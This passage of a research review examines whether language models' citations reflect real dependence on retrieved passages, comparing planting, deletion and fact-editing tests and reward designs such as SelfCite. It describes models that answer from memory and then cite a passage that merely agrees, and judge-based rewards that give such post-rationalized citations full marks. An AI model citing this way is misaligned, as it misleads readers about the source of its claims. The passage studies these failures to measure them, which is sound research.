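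A citation that doesn't change isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that supports the answer, would pass the planting test, because a stray "Berlin" in another document would not change its citation. The 14.0% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations. It measures how easily shared wording attracts a citation, much as it would attract a match in a text search.

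van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for this kind of matching inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to start a citation.

When the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, a signal at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected whether the model cited it. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most important influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite based on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

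The experiment's design made name matching likely to stand out. The irrelevant documents had the same form as the relevant ones but concerned other subjects, so the main difference between the two runs was whether the names matched. A document about Uganda's currency would have better tested whether the model cites a passage that has the right name but not the answer. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

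### Deleting the passage

The removal test measures dependence more directly than the planting test. One deletes the cited passage E from the retrieved context C and measures how much less probable the original answer R becomes:

drop(E) = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without E).

In *context ablation*, researchers delete part of the context and run the model again with the same question. Deleting each sentence in turn takes one run per sentence, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sentences and fit a linear formula to the results, assuming that only a few sentences matter. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) proposes deleting one sentence at a time but comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just those in the answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026)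 studies how few runs are enough to approximate the effect of deleting each passage.

If removing a retrieved passage makes an answer much less probable, the drop can come from losing the passage's style. Suppose the answer is "Bosses shut the bridge because of cracks", and the model had learned about the cracks in training. Without the passage, the model might still give cracks as the reason but be much less likely to use the word "Bosses".

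| Retrieved context | Probability of "Bosses" | Probability of "cracks" | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With B's article | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| Without B's article | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.044 |

The drop is about 2.3 for the two words together, which would make B's article look essential, but only 0.02 at the word "cracks". The answer depended on the article for its wording but hardly at all for its content. An investigator who cares about the fact should therefore measure the drop at the words that state it.

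The drop can also be too small because another passage states the same fact or the model has memorised it. Changing the fact in the passages helps tell these cases apart.

| Where the model could get the fact | Cited passage deleted | Fact changed in the cited passage | Fact changed in every passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the cited passage | answer goes | answer changes | answer changes |
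| The cited passage or another passage | answer stays | either is possible | answer changes |
| The cited passage or memory, and the model defers to the passage | answer stays | answer changes | answer changes |
| Memory, and the model ignores the passages | answer stays | answer stays | answer stays |

Deleting the cited passage gives the same result in the last three rows. The third row also shows that deletion and editing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same citation. A model that knows the capital of Germany may still answer "Berlin" when the document is deleted but answer "Bonn" when the document is edited to say so, because what the document states can affect the answer even when the model doesn't need the document to give one.

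### Evidence on duplicates and memory

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested passages by removing, replacing or duplicating them. Many of their questions required facts from two passages. Removing both did far more damage than removing either one, so testing passages one at a time would have missed much of what the answers depended on. Duplicating a passage often left the answer unchanged but could alter the model's stated confidence.

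They also report that removing a passage caused large changes in the model's behaviour, even in many cases where measured answer quality stayed the same. Half of their behaviour measure is the amount of change in which passages the model lists as used. The model can't list a passage that has been removed, so removing one it had listed automatically changes the list. That part of the result is therefore weak evidence of any deeper change.

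*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives another example of redundancy. One attribution method, TracLLM, picked three of the six passages supplied with each question. These three alone gave the largest model the same accuracy gain as all six. Removing them eliminated only 44% of that gain, presumably because the remaining passages contained much of the same information.

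In the study's main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with three passages from that collection and three from documents held back from the fine-tuning. They adapted four attribution methods to predict which passages contained knowledge already in the model's parameters. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, and at most 52%.

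This partly reflects how the researchers labelled the passages. The labels record whether a passage came from the fine-tuning data, but the model might still have relied on the copy in its context. The firmer finding is that fine-tuning changed which passages ranked highest, although the text stayed the same. Scores also generally fell for the methods that use the answer's probability, as expected if knowledge in the parameters masks a passage's effect.

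### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers depended on the retrieved passages by editing those passages. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

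The models often followed the edited passages even when the result was absurd. Given a passage with the date changed, one wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967. Across six models, only 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory, with the highest share from Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (about 15 billion). The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for their other claims.

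The rates depended heavily on how false the new year was.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date that is off by 150 years may just be showing good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest to a test of provenance. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but also stated the true one and objected to the source. No other model did this more than five times. If more capable models detect edits more often, this kind of test will become harder to interpret.

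The first version of the experiment also leaked true values, because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this and dropping questions that contained the true value cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Even the corrected figures don't measure how many citations are unfaithful. In one case, the question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model named Jerry Reed, gave the film's true year in brackets and cited three passages in which the year had been changed to a wrong one. Abbas and colleagues counted the claim as coming from the model's memory, which was fair for the year, but the model could have found the actor's name in those passages.

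The experiment also shows how common the case in the third row of the earlier table is. For 220 of its claims, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages, yet it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them. Editing the passages showed that these 191 answers depended on them, though deleting the passages would often have suggested otherwise.

This helps explain why deletion did poorly at identifying claims from memory. The drop from deleting a single passage had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. The same kind of comparison over the whole sentence averaged 0.67 to 0.70. But the best scores mostly reflected what the model already knew. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could make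 without the passages, the AUC fell to 0.65.

Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, and these performed at about chance. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had a cited passage containing the number in the claim. A reader comparing each claim with its passage would have caught all 35, so the programs had overlooked that the number wasn't there.

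### Rewarding support or dependence

A reward for correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations, so developers could reward the citations directly. Many such rewards measure whether the cited text supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a research agent, uses a second model to give each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points, depending on whether the cited text supports it fully, partially or not at all. The paper calls the resulting score faithfulness, but a post-rationalized citation would get full marks if the passage supported the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar judge and gives 40% of the citation reward for correct structure.

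Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward dependence instead. For a statement r and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E).

The model first writes a statement and then proposes ten citations for it, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the model is unlikely to produce it without them. So a citation chosen after the answer is a post-rationalization only if the system chose it because it fits the answer, rather than because the answer depended on it.

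The reward handles duplicates fairly well. Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.60 with both newspapers' articles, 0.58 with either one alone, and 0.06 with neither. Citing one article earns log(0.58/0.58), which is zero, but citing both earns log(0.60/0.06), about 2.3. The reward works less well for facts the model has memorised. If the probability without either article were 0.58, citing both would earn only 0.03, and small differences in wording could decide which citation earns the most.

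Choosing citations this way raised the average citation score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model on the chosen citations raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o assigned the scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. This is good evidence that rewarding dependence can improve support, but it doesn't show how many more of the citations were faithful.

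Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during training and penalising a model whenever its citation moves. This would take few resources and need no judge. But they always added the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore stray phrases there. It could still answer from memory and cite whichever passage agreed with its answer. It would be safer to train with one test and evaluate with another, such as changing facts in the passages.

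### From passages to training data

Some of these methods came from research on training data. ContextCite applies the approach of *Datamodels* to passages instead of training examples, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also evaluate it with the linear datamodeling score. Testing each random deletion of passages takes only one more run of the model, so researchers can study problems such as redundancy at a scale that retraining rarely allows.

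The planting test could also be adapted to tools that attribute outputs to training data. A tester would copy a few words of an output into an unrelated training document, recompute that document's score without retraining the model, and compare its rank before and after the change. The model never trained on the altered version, so the edit could not have influenced the output. If the document jumps to the top of the ranking, shared wording was enough to put it there.

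The citation rates don't carry over to training-data attribution. The retrieval experiments don't show how well an influence function can trace the training data of a model that moves 14% of its citations when researchers plant words.

A faithful citation also does not identify any training data. Suppose the model's answer about the bridge changes whenever somebody edits A's article in its input. The answer then depends on that article, and the citation to A is faithful. But the model learned from its training data how to read English, pick out the cause of a closure and write in short sentences about "bosses", and some of that data may have come from B's archive. Deleting A's article from the input changes none of this. If the model still mentions the cracks after every passage is removed from the input, it probably learned about them in training, and finding out from which documents would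 again require retraining.
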